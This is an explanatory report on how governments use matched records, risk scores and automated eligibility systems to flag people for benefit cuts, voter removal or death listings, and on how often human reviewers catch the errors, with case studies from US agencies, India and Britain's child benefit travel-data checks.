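# Government decisions based on surveillance data, and whether human supervision corrects their errors

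## What are these systems, and what do governments claim for them?

Governments hold records on almost everyone, covering wages, addresses, benefit claims, border crossings and deaths. Agencies use computers to compare and score these records, and officials use the results to help decide whose benefits to stop, which families to investigate, and whom to detain or identify. Much of this data is surveillance data, because agencies and companies collected it by routinely monitoring whole populations, not because they suspected any one person. When a tool flags someone, an official (the *supervisor*, or reviewer) usually looks at the case before the agency takes an *adverse action*, meaning a step that harms the person, such as suspending a payment or making an arrest.

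### Four kinds of tool

*Data matching* compares records from two or more databases to find people whose entries conflict. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has used it to check recipients of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which states run and USDA oversees. In May 2025, USDA told states to hand over their lists of recipients, which it then checked against Social Security and immigration records. USDA (2026) reported that the lists from 29 state agencies contained 185,986 recipients listed as dead in Social Security records, and 441,572 with an implausible Social Security number such as 111-11-1111. Each such result is a *flag*, a tool's signal that a case deserves suspicion or attention.

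A *risk score* is a number, computed from past records, that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome. Nevada buys such scores for its SNAP cases from the software company SAS. According to SAS (2026), the state receives a monthly score for how likely each benefit determination is to be wrong, and caseworkers start with the cases that combine a high chance of error with a large sum of money. A case can score high because it resembles earlier cases that turned out to be wrong, even if none of its records contradict each other.

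*Biometric matching* identifies people by comparing measurements of their bodies, such as face or fingerprint scans, with stored measurements. London's Metropolitan Police sets up cameras in busy streets and compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. When the software reports a match, an officer decides whether to stop the person. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle pointed out in *Socializing Data* (2022) that a facial image is useful only in relation to other data. Police need a database to compare it with, and the result depends on the quality of the images the software learned from.

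*Automated eligibility* systems apply a programme's rules and carry out the result themselves. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) includes a Texas system in a list of approved practices. The state uses a "bot", a program that performs fixed steps inside another computer system, to compare SNAP cases with death records. When the bot finds a perfect match for a recipient who lives alone, it updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action. Automation can also work in the recipient's favour. In Illinois, a bot processes the periodic reports of households whose circumstances have not changed, and passes incomplete reports and reported changes to a caseworker.

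### From a record to a stopped payment

In an invented but ordinary case, a retired man lives alone on a small pension and food stamps (SNAP). His brother dies, and the person who reports the death to the Social Security Administration gives the living man's Social Security number by mistake. The administration collects these reports so that it can stop paying pensions to the dead. Some months later, the man's state sends its list of SNAP recipients to the federal government, where analysts match it to the death records by Social Security number. They infer that someone is collecting a dead man's benefits and return the flagged case to the state.

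A caseworker now reviews the flag. She may telephone the man, find him alive and *override* the flag, which means departing from what the tool recommends. If she accepts it instead, the state suspends his payments. He learns of the suspension from a letter or from finding his card empty, and has to appeal by proving that he is alive. The state has treated a mistake in a pension record as evidence of theft, although nobody lied. In Texas, the notice goes out before a caseworker decides anything, so the man recorded as dead may be the first person to check the record.

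He is a *false positive*, a person who is flagged although the suspicion is wrong. The number of false positives depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of everyone checked for whom the suspicion is true. Very few food stamp accounts belong to dead people, so even a tool that seldom errs can flag many people who are alive. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, said in States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that programmers have little solid data for building a detector because real fraud is rare. She wanted human review for that reason, but warned that reviewers who do not know a tool's limits will defer to it too much. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent checking *automation bias*.

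Many inferences also rest on a *proxy*, something recorded that stands in for what the agency wants to know. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes how Dutch authorities looked for welfare fraud in the mid-2000s by comparing a home's water consumption with the number of people who claimed to live there. Britain's tax authority later used travel records as a proxy for emigration when it checked child benefit.

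### The two-part assumption

Officials who defend these tools usually claim both that the records are accurate enough for an agency to act on and that a supervisor will correct the cases where they are not.

Suppose a tool flags *N* people and is wrong about a share *w* of them, and supervisors catch a share *c* of the wrong flags. Then *N* × *w* × (1 − *c*) people suffer an adverse action because of a false suspicion. Claim (a) is that *w* is small, and claim (b) is that *c* is close to one. If a tool makes 10,000 flags and a fifth are wrong, supervisors who catch nine errors in ten leave 200 people wrongly penalised, and supervisors who catch half leave 1,000. Supervisors could catch every wrong flag by rejecting all flags, so claim (b) has to mean that they can tell wrong flags from right ones, which takes more than a willingness to reject flags.

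Officials are confident that data helps agencies fight fraud. Renata Miskell, a senior Treasury official, told a congressional subcommittee in January 2026 that fraud and improper payments decline when agencies have "timely access to authoritative data" before they pay (Miskell, *Statement of Renata Miskell*, 2026). At the same hearing, Kenneth Dieffenbach, who heads the federal committee that pursues pandemic fraud, said that data analytics "shine a bright light on what's actually happening" (FedScoop, *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say*, 2026).

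Dieffenbach also endorsed (b), telling the subcommittee that there has to be a human in the loop. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, went further. He wanted a fraud investigator to examine the algorithms' output, because it contains only indicators of fraud. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake quotes a spokesperson for Michigan's health and human services department, who stated (b) most directly: "The eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision."

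In public argument, officials sometimes present flags as findings. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, said that nearly 200,000 dead people were receiving SNAP and that half a million people were drawing double benefits, according to Agri-Pulse's *States respond to claims of fraud in SNAP*. In its written report, USDA called its results discrepancies that "could signal" improper payments, and asked states to review a sample of each kind of flag. Yet the department also multiplied every flag by $2,256, a full year of average benefits, which turned 185,986 death flags into $420 million of annual "implied dollars". That total is correct only if every flag is correct. The department's own inspector general was more careful with similar data. In USDA OIG's *Evaluation of Ohio's Use of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Administrative Funds* (2026), inspectors found anomalous data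 for 17,000 of 917,000 Ohio households and cautioned that the anomalies "may or may not represent actual errors".

### Why states wanted to see this way

Governments' wish for a complete view from the centre is older than computers. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that modern states sort people, land and trades into standard categories to make them *legible*, or readable from the centre and so easier to control. Coyle adopted his argument and added that governments use these categories to make decisions and people respond, so over time society comes to resemble the categories. When life changes faster than the categories, they describe it less well. She found the same hope of a complete view in several computer-age projects, from Chile's attempt at a computer-planned economy under Salvador Allende to a British government control room after 2019.

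Welfare agencies have a particular reason to want legibility, since they must decide who is poor or sick enough to qualify. For most of the twentieth century they left much of that judgement to the officials who dealt with applicants. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that they in effect make policy through their *discretion*, the room they have to judge each case. Discretion lets a caseworker consider an explanation, but it also lets two caseworkers treat identical families differently. Scholars whom Zajko reviewed describe a shift from street-level to "system-level" bureaucracy, in which much of the judgement moves to the people who design the software.

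In 2022, Robert Austin was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter when Texas's automated eligibility system refused them food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They qualified for all three. He phoned repeatedly but never reached anyone who could explain the refusal. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian hostile to such systems, opens with his story and reports that legal aid lawyers traced the error to the software.

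Computer matching began in earnest in the 1970s and 1980s, as agencies moved their files into databases. GAO told a Senate hearing in 1982 that matching was a relatively cheap way to find erroneous payments, and in 1986 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that agencies were using it to look for unreported income, duplicate benefits and cheques mailed to the dead. Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 to regulate the practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026). That same year Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, published an influential article on what he called *dataveillance*, the systematic monitoring of people through their data instead of by watching them. He distinguished monitoring one identified person for a reason from mass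 dataveillance, the monitoring of a group to find someone worth a closer look, which would include checking an entire benefit list against death records.

By 2019 Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, saw these practices as a new form of government. In a report on the "digital welfare state" he described social protection that uses digital tools to predict, surveil and punish as well as to pay, and warned of "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". Zajko, who quoted the warning four years later, thought the novelty was overstated. He wrote that artificial intelligence still had a limited place in welfare offices in 2023, and that the main problems, including suspicion of claimants and opaque decisions, long predated it. His historical point has held up better than his description of limited use, because use of the technology in the United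 States has expanded since 2025.

### The case for the tools

Unaided officials make expensive mistakes. Federal agencies estimated their improper payments at nearly $162 billion in fiscal year 2024, including innocent errors as well as fraud. Congressional Research Service analysts calculated that agencies attributed $765.8 billion of overpayments between 2021 and 2024 to problems with access to data. For about 73% of that sum, the agency could have consulted the data it needed but did not. The federal budget office classes this as human error, which a computer could avoid by checking every payment against the data.

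Checking before payment is also cheaper than trying to recover the money afterwards, known as "pay and chase". A pilot that used the full federal death file to screen payments prevented or identified $113.5 million of improper payments in its first year and cost $4.6 million, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation that cited GAO's figures. Miskell credited the Treasury with preventing or recovering more than $1.9 billion of cheque fraud over two years with the help of machine learning. She also reported that a system that spots people enrolled in several states at once had identified about $1.3 billion of improper payments in fiscal 2025. Catching an error early can also spare a household a debt, because recipients usually have to repay any overpayment.

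Another claimed benefit is consistency. Coyle, who is no enthusiast, accepted that automation is more reliable, accurate, faster and cheaper than people in routine work, and that it copes better with complex data. But when circumstances change in ways that past data did not contain, the statistical patterns break down and human judgement is again better. If she is right, it makes sense for software to handle ordinary cases and people to handle unusual ones, which is roughly the arrangement that (b) promises.

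The savings figures still deserve some caution. The Treasury Department's *About Do Not Pay* says the government's central screening service helped to prevent, identify and recover $11.7 billion "in improper payments" in fiscal 2025. The department's *Do Not Pay* describes the same $11.7 billion as "potential fraud and improper payments", so the total may include money that an unknown number of people were entitled to.

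### The spread since 2025

States are rushing to adopt software for food aid largely because payment errors will cost them money. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025, most states whose SNAP payment error rate reaches 6% will eventually have to pay 5 to 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, and Blake cited a Brookings Institution finding that 35 states could owe a share at those rates. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the SAS product that Nevada uses, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

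Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, reads cases before the state approves them and marks apparent inconsistencies. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that David Knezek, the health and human services department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, more than a team of people could manage in a year. In about 1,500 case reads, it had found more than $150,000 of potential errors, or roughly $100 a case. An eligibility specialist reviews each discrepancy and makes the decision. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, which one would need to know to judge how many of its errors the specialists must correct. Nevada's caseworkers likewise investigate the highest-scoring cases before anyone changes a benefit.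 They found $130,000 of monthly overpayments in the first two months, and the state maintains that the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays.

Federal rules already require some of the missing evidence. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service requires states to get approval before using artificial intelligence in SNAP, and to explain how they will monitor its accuracy and audit individual actions when someone appeals. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state whether it got that approval.

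The official error rate used for the penalty counts overpayments and underpayments but, as States Newsroom reported, leaves out wrongful rejections of applicants. The penalty therefore discourages reviewers from overpaying families but not from turning away eligible ones.

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans, uses a different design in its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), which began in six states on 1 January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031. Companies use artificial intelligence to help review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and knee arthroscopy for arthritis, before Medicare pays. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, promised that final decisions to refuse coverage would rest with "licensed clinicians, not machines". The human check therefore applies to refusals,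 where a mistake hurts the patient. But the companies that use the technology must also supply the clinicians, and CMS pays them based on how much they reduce unnecessary services and spending. It adjusts the payments for quality measures, including speed and the experience of patients and doctors. Requiring licensed clinicians does not settle whether those adjustments outweigh the financial reward for refusing.

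Do Not Pay, the broadest of these systems, is a Treasury service that lets federal agencies and states check payees against databases of deaths, debts, prison records and barred contractors before paying them. It grew from a 2010 order by President Barack Obama. In August 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, said it had so far "failed as a tool for comprehensive screening" and set out to expand it. In *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, Vought (2025) told agencies to rewrite their privacy notices so that they could send more records to the Treasury. He also announced a four-year waiver of the matching agreements that the 1988 law requires. These are written contracts meant to secure due process and information quality, among other things. Agencies instead sign a data-sharing agreement with the Treasury.

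Do Not Pay does not stop a payment by itself. A match gives the paying agency a reason to investigate, but the Congressional Research Service stressed that it does not show that the person is ineligible. An agency official has to determine that. Before a state cuts someone's benefits based on the service's data, it must give the person notice and a chance to respond, according to a summary of the rules in PolicyRisk's *OMB Plugs VA Data into 'Do Not Pay' to Save Tax Dollars*. Some agencies that use the service have told the government that it does not reduce their improper payments. GAO, which supports wider use of such data, has warned that agencies will keep getting unreliable results from eligibility databases unless there are common rules for the databases' quality and compatibility.

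## How do government records come to misdescribe people?

Claim (a), that the records are accurate enough to act on, involves more than one kind of accuracy. A record can differ from the facts of a person's life in several unrelated ways, and correcting one kind of error may leave the others untouched. Not every difference is a mistake, however. The Canadian scholars Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson wrote in 2000 that surveillance systems break people into separate flows of data and reassemble them as "data doubles". Abbey (2025), in *The Void of Surveillance*, explains that they thought agencies built these doubles to inform decisions, not to represent a person. A double that works well for one decision can be badly wrong for another, and that difference was central to a dispute about very old Americans.

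### The missing deaths

On 4 March 2025 President Donald Trump told Congress that government databases listed 3.9 million people aged 130 to 139 and 3.5 million in their 140s, and that money was going to many of them. Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting team known as the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had made similar claims. These people were listed in the Numident, the Social Security Administration's file on everyone to whom it has issued a number.

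The Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) counted 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 Americans aged 100 or over were alive. The auditors thought that most of the others had died decades ago, before electronic reporting, and that the SSA had never received or recorded reports of their deaths.

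The administration was paying only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million, or 0.2%, which is fewer than the number of centenarians thought to be living. Lee Dudek, its acting commissioner, pointed out that it manages payments in a separate file (Fortune, 2025). Trump and Musk had assumed that an empty field meant someone was alive, and that anyone alive was being paid.

The agency sometimes issues a person a second number and links the two entries. The same audit found about 1.7 million people whose deaths the agency had recorded in only one of their two entries. One man, born in 1901, was listed under one number as having died in 1988 but had no recorded death under the other.

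Officials had known about the gaps for years and decided to leave them. After an earlier audit, they estimated that adding presumed deaths would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million and bring the agency little benefit. They also worried about recording living people as dead. This was reasonable for an agency concerned with paying pensions, but the administration also copies the recorded deaths into its Death Master File, which it shares with other agencies and with Do Not Pay. The auditors calculated that more than one in ten deceased people were missing from that file. They also found that employers and individuals had reported $8.5 billion of earnings over five years under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. One number appeared on 405 wage reports, which suggests that people were working under numbers that were not theirs.

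In May 2025 DOGE announced that the administration had marked as dead about 12.3 million people listed as 120 or older, according to NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed 'Major Cleanup' of Social Security Records* (2025). Some cases remained, including people with two or more birth dates on file. Jeremiah Schofield, a senior official at the time, said in a whistleblower disclosure attached to a letter from Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) that staff screened the entries for anyone who might be alive. After a test run, they wanted to wait two to four weeks in case someone came to an office to report that their benefits had stopped, but Dudek told them to go ahead at once. The clean-up made the file more useful to other agencies. Schofield had told DOGE that it would save nothing in benefits, because those people were not receiving any.

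### Records that do a job

In a second dispute, in April 2025, DOGE posted that tens of thousands of unemployment claimants were over 115, under five or not yet born. *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026) explains that these were "pseudo claim records", which officials had deliberately created with implausible birth dates to support anti-fraud work that the US Department of Labor encouraged.

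Chuncheng Liu spent ten months with neighbourhood officials in a northern Chinese city, and danah boyd spent four years studying the US Census Bureau. Both found civil servants who cared more about a record's effects than about whether it matched the facts. When a census return lists a three-year-old as the parent of a 37-year-old, staff assume that someone reversed the relationship and swap it without asking the household. Because too many people give an age ending in 0 or 5, the bureau also smooths the ages, making some individual records false to make the published table more accurate. When staff cannot reach a household, they estimate who lives there. Utah sued to stop this practice after the 2000 census. A senior demographer at the bureau answered that leaving the household out amounted to recording that nobody lived there, and the Supreme Court ruled for the bureau.

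Liu and boyd conclude that agencies should judge data by their fitness for a purpose, and that the standard of proof should rise with the risk of the decision. A sanction against one person needs better evidence than a population estimate does. For example, a smoothed age does no harm in a census table, but it would be a poor reason to stop somebody's pension. Their argument therefore doesn't justify every reuse of an agency's records.

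Records can also be useful to officials without being accurate. The Chinese officials had to document volunteer events with more than 15 participants, so they put passers-by in the group photographs. One office used an app to delete rubbish from a picture instead of sending volunteers to clear it. These records were useful because they satisfied inspectors. Liu and boyd want imperfect data to serve public purposes instead of narrow administrative ones, and to include a history that shows outsiders who changed what.

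### The living recorded as dead

The Social Security Administration also records some living people as dead. In 2025 it posted 5.6 million deaths and determined that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were wrong, according to SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). Sometimes a technician types the wrong number, and sometimes a relative, a bank or another agency sends a mistaken report. A person wrongly recorded as dead may lose a bank account or be refused credit, and has to prove their identity at a face-to-face interview.

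The 0.22% covers only discovered errors, and the agency often does not know what caused them. Auditors examined the files of 175 people whom the agency had wrongly recorded as dead between 2020 and 2024. In 78 of the files, staff had not recorded the required explanation for entering or removing the death. The auditors noted that without this information the agency could not look for root causes.

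Schofield also described false deaths that staff entered deliberately. In April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the agency to enter death dates for more than 6,000 living immigrants, whom it called convicted criminals or suspected terrorists. Schofield's office refused, but the agency's technology office entered them. Staff there had first checked the list and found about 40 people whose details did not match their Social Security numbers. That check could catch mistaken identities, but the death dates were false even for people who were correctly identified. The agency removed all the dates some months later. FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* reports that the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, has denied that it marked living people as dead. His account and Schofield's agree more closely about a further list of 2.7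 million people, which DHS sent later that April, since Schofield knew of no death dates entered for them by the time he left in October.

In India, being wrongly recorded as dead can end an old person's only regular income. Haryana's Family ID database links records of birth, death, work, property and tax, and the state has used it since 2020 to decide who qualifies for welfare. The database listed Dhuli Chand as dead, and his monthly pension of 2,750 rupees (about $33) stopped. Six months later, in September 2022, he put on wedding clothes and rode a chariot to see officials in Rohtak, with a band and a placard stating that he was alive. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists in India, found that Haryana had declared more than 300,000 people dead in three years, thousands of them wrongly. Even 3,000 errors would be about 1% of those declarations, over four times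 the American rate, although the two counts rely on different ways of finding mistakes.

Reporters have traced some of these errors to confusion between people or databases, even when the person affected had told the government nothing false. Navin Kumar of Sonepat learned that he was recorded as dead when he registered for the Family ID. Officials had put his name on the death certificate of his father, who died in 2018, according to Magzter's *ONE ID MANY BENEFITS*. An official told The Tribune that another Haryana man lost his pension because the family database lacked his updated national identity details.

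A false entry can be harder to correct than to make. Ashok Jatav, a farm labourer in Madhya Pradesh, went to a district office to ask why his farm support payments had stopped. The man at the computer told him that he was listed as having died in 2021. People's Archive of Rural India reported that his repeated attempts to have the entry corrected had all failed.

### Citizens on an old record

Records that were correct when they were made can also become outdated. The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), which DHS runs, began about 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the department linked it to Social Security data and let states upload their whole voter rolls to look for noncitizens. Many immigrants get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and ProPublica's *DHS Agreement Reveals Risks of Using Social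 Security Data* explains that the Social Security Administration's citizenship data are often out of date for these people.

Difficulty linking records made this worse. SAVE checks a person's Social Security record first, and if that does not show that the person is a citizen, DHS searches elsewhere. Some of the most accurate information was in the department's own immigration files. But DHS needed an immigration identity number to search them, which voters do not supply when they register and officials could not always find, as The Texas Tribune reported in February 2026.

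Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. One was Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and had been a citizen for more than a decade. In NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), he described a letter from his county giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship or lose his registration. Texas might already have had the proof. Its Department of Public Safety asks for evidence of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driving licence, but the secretary of state's office did not check with the department before sending out the lists. When Travis County asked, it learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had shown proof.

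Nobody knows how many of the Texas flags were wrong. In 97 counties that gave data to The Texas Tribune, more than 5% of the flagged voters were citizens, but many others never answered. Of the 84 voters flagged in Denton County, 12 proved that they were citizens and 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not. The other 58 cases are unresolved, so between 14% and 83% of the county's flags could be wrong. The county removed people who missed the deadline, but their removal does not confirm that the flags were correct.

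Missouri told local officials to stop flagged voters from voting while it checked them. In Boone County, the clerk found that one flagged voter was a man her own staff had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony. DHS later gained access to passport records, which are more up to date for some naturalised citizens. Missouri then sent out revised lists based on the better records, which cut the number of suspected noncitizens in St. Louis County from 691 to 133.

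Brian Broderick, who heads the division responsible for SAVE, accepts that the system cannot always find the latest citizenship information and says states must decide what to do with the results. Under federal guidance, states should contact the voter and not treat a result as conclusive, according to Biometric Update's *USCIS expands program to verify voter citizenship using partial social security numbers*. USCIS told PolitiFact that it checks flags by hand for inconsistencies before returning them. Texas said it had not reviewed the flags before passing them to counties because it is not an investigative agency.

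The Washington Times (2026) reported an official accuracy rate of 98% for 2025, down from 99% the year before. That rate measures how often employees reached the right answer in manual checks. A county clerk would need to know the share of flagged voters who were citizens, which the rate does not measure.

In June 2026 federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the new system unlawful and wrote that agencies had used "citizenship data that they knew to be unreliable". By then states had checked more than 60 million voters and SAVE had flagged about 21,000, according to NPR's *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). The Supreme Court let the system resume in September while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the ban stopped officials from making individual inquiries that the law allows. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial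 data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Checking a passport database can correct an outdated citizenship entry, but no comparable check can fix a proxy, because the record may be accurate and still measure something else. An airline booking, for example, is evidence that someone planned to travel but may be poor evidence of where they live. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a year's income evenly over its fortnights, which misstated the fortnightly income of anyone whose work was irregular.

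The problem is harder to see when a tool learns from past cases. Its developers train it to predict a *label*, the recorded outcome of each case. *Label bias* arises when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one the agency cares about. The usual example is predictive policing, where arrests stand in for crime. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 burglaries a year. Police make arrests for 100 of them in the first district and 200 in the second, which has more patrols. Even if every arrest is recorded correctly, a model trained on these records will rate the second district as twice as dangerous. If commanders then send still more patrols there, the difference in arrests will be larger the next year, even though the two districts still have the same number of burglaries.

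In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a model's output shapes the data later used to retrain it. They note that retraining on new data is the usual way to keep a model current and helps when the world has changed, but in such a loop it can entrench the original bias. Welfare agencies face a similar problem because they learn about fraud mostly from the cases they chose to investigate. A fraud score built on those findings reflects the agency's past choices about whom to investigate.

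### People with few records

Someone who sells food from home may leave almost none of the wage and tax records that a salaried job creates, so governments that want to help the poor have the least information about many of the people they are looking for. Some governments have turned to mobile phone records, using patterns of calls and other activity as a proxy for poverty.

Devpolicy, a development policy blog, compares two trials of using phone data to identify poor people. During the pandemic, Togo used satellite images to find its poorer districts and phone records to find poor subscribers within them. In the rural programme, this method found 47% of poor people, compared with 33% using geography alone. In Bangladesh, Emily Aiken and four co-authors found that phone data identified 32% of the poorest households. A *proxy means test*, which estimates a household's living standard from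 factors such as its housing, education and possessions, identified 52%.

The results are compatible, because phone data was compared with a different method in each country. Phone records can sometimes distinguish a poor household from its better-off neighbour, which geographic targeting cannot do. A household survey measures living conditions more directly and did better than phone data, though it costs more. Togo's 47% and Bangladesh's 32% don't show that phone data worked better in Togo, since the populations and target groups were different. Even the better method in each country missed about half of the people it was meant to identify.

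About 15% of people in Togo's rural programme lived in households without a phone, and were at risk of exclusion however accurate the model was. An analyst who tests such a model only on phone owners will not notice these people, and average accuracy can improve for years while the same families remain excluded.

People also change what their records show once they know, or guess, how the state uses them. Indonesia made temporary cash payments to poor households and, in later rounds, considered their employment when ranking them. In the year after those rounds, formal employment fell by around 8%, mainly because fewer recipients moved into formal jobs. The study's proposed explanation is that households near the threshold feared losing future help if a registered job made their income visible. Coyle's point about people coming to resemble the state's categories applies here too, though these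 households had a reason to look poorer on paper.

### Better than what?

These errors don't show that agencies should stop using records, because the alternatives are also imperfect. People misreport their circumstances, by accident or on purpose, and officials without data miss things. Most states ask new voters only to swear that they are citizens. SAVE did find some who were not, and clerks rightly removed them. But the Texas evidence suggests that self-reports are more reliable than one might expect. The 14 noncitizens whom Denton County identified had all answered the citizenship question truthfully on their forms, and election workers had registered them anyway. Officials could have found them by rereading the forms, without a federal database.

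Whether a record is good enough therefore depends on the decision and on the available alternative. To test a tool that uses such records, an agency would draw a random sample of the people it flags and use independent evidence to establish whether each was flagged correctly, before taking any adverse action. It would also check a sample of people the tool did not flag, including people absent from the data, to see whom it misses. It would then test the realistic alternative the same way, on the same population and with a similar budget. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues add that the comparison should extend to the decisions officials make with the tool, since a more accurate prediction is of little use if it does not improve those decisions.

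A small random sample can be enough to estimate how much of a list is wrong. When DHS sent its list of 2.7 million people to be marked as dead, one of Schofield's colleagues drew 25 names at random and looked them up. None was dead, and the great majority were citizens or lawful permanent residents. That result gave 95% confidence that less than about 11% of the people on the whole list were dead, which was ample reason to refuse the request. Texas could have estimated the share of wrong flags among its 2,724 to within about six percentage points by checking 300, provided that it established the facts for everyone in the sample, including those who ignored the letter.

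The agency would still have to weigh one kind of error against the other:

*total harm = (missed cases × harm of each) + (wrong flags × harm of each) + cost of the method*

A sample can provide the counts, but it takes a political judgement to decide how many noncitizens on the roll would justify removing one eligible voter. Officials who quote a single accuracy rate have in effect made that judgement without saying so.

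An agency can sometimes use a weak proxy safely by using it only to decide which cases to check. The Social Security Administration looks for people aged 90 or older who receive payments but have not used Medicare for three years. These people may have died, or they may just have been healthy. According to the agency's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025), staff use this information to choose whom to contact, and then try to interview the person. They stop the payments if they establish that the person is dead.

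## What happened when Britain checked child benefit against travel records?

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also used a weak proxy to choose which cases to check, but it stopped people's payments before contacting them. Between August and October 2025 it suspended child benefit for 23,794 families because airline data suggested they had left the country. It later accepted that about 60% of them were eligible. In HMRC's pilot of the same kind of match a year earlier, experienced staff had looked at each case before any payment stopped. Comparing the two stages gives some idea of how much an early human check helps.

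HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. The parent normally has to live in the United Kingdom. Someone who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, puts overpayments of all kinds at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. HMRC originally attributed between £10 million and £30 million of overpayments a year to people who had left the country.

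### From a flight booking to a suspected emigrant

HMRC sent each claimant's name, date of birth, address and National Insurance number to the Home Office, the interior ministry. Analysts there looked for each claimant in Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines and other carriers must submit before an international journey. They sent back the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

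Inferring from these data that a parent has emigrated requires assuming that she took the outward flight and never came back. The first assumption fails when someone cancels at the last minute or misses the plane, because the airline may already have sent her details. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, which could have shown whether she left. The second assumption is even weaker, because the match covered only flights. A parent who flew to France and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to have stayed there. Someone from Belfast who flew back to Dublin and drove across the land border also appeared to have stayed abroad, since the Home Office has no data from Dublin Airport.

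*'Deeply troubling'*, an article by the Northern Irish investigative news site The Detail, describes several people whose child benefit HMRC stopped. One had booked a trip to Norway for a wedding that was cancelled. Another was in intensive care with sepsis on the day she supposedly emigrated, and a third had turned back at the departure gate when her child had an epileptic seizure. HMRC wrote to Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, claiming that she had moved to Spain. She had never been there and had no passport, so she assumed the letter was a scam and ignored it until the money failed to arrive. Somebody else's journey seems to have been recorded under her name, so better records of ferry crossings would not have helped her.

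The Home Office had told HMRC that the travel data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. Officials therefore relied on the checks that came afterwards, and never on claim (a) for the travel data alone.

### The pilot

HMRC ran the pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant being a government employee posted abroad. Experienced compliance staff then checked the other 4,183 in the Pay As You Earn system (PAYE), through which employers deduct tax from wages. They looked for evidence that the person had kept a job in Britain during or after the supposed absence. This took some judgement, because a pension from a former employer also appears in the system, and a company director can draw a salary from anywhere.

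The PAYE check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches investigated. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for evidence that they lived in Britain. It eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible, or 54% of all the matches investigated and 61% of the people whose payments it had suspended. The other 1,411 were eligible.

HMRC's final count was 1,938 false positives among the people investigated, and staff had caught 527 of them before payments stopped, so *c* in claim (b) was about 0.27. The other 73% had to correct the error themselves by producing documents. Even careful staff could not have caught everyone, because payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or live on benefits. These groups make up the majority of cases, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

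Some of the later decisions were also wrong. In *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2025), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that 933 of the 3,656 had proved eligible and that nearly three-quarters were non-compliant. By the time the auditors counted, 1,411 had proved eligible. The Detail reported that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were reversed on appeal. HMRC also ended payments to people who never answered its letters, so some findings were based on the lack of a reply. A family that had emigrated would be expected not to reply, but Pearson did not reply at first either.

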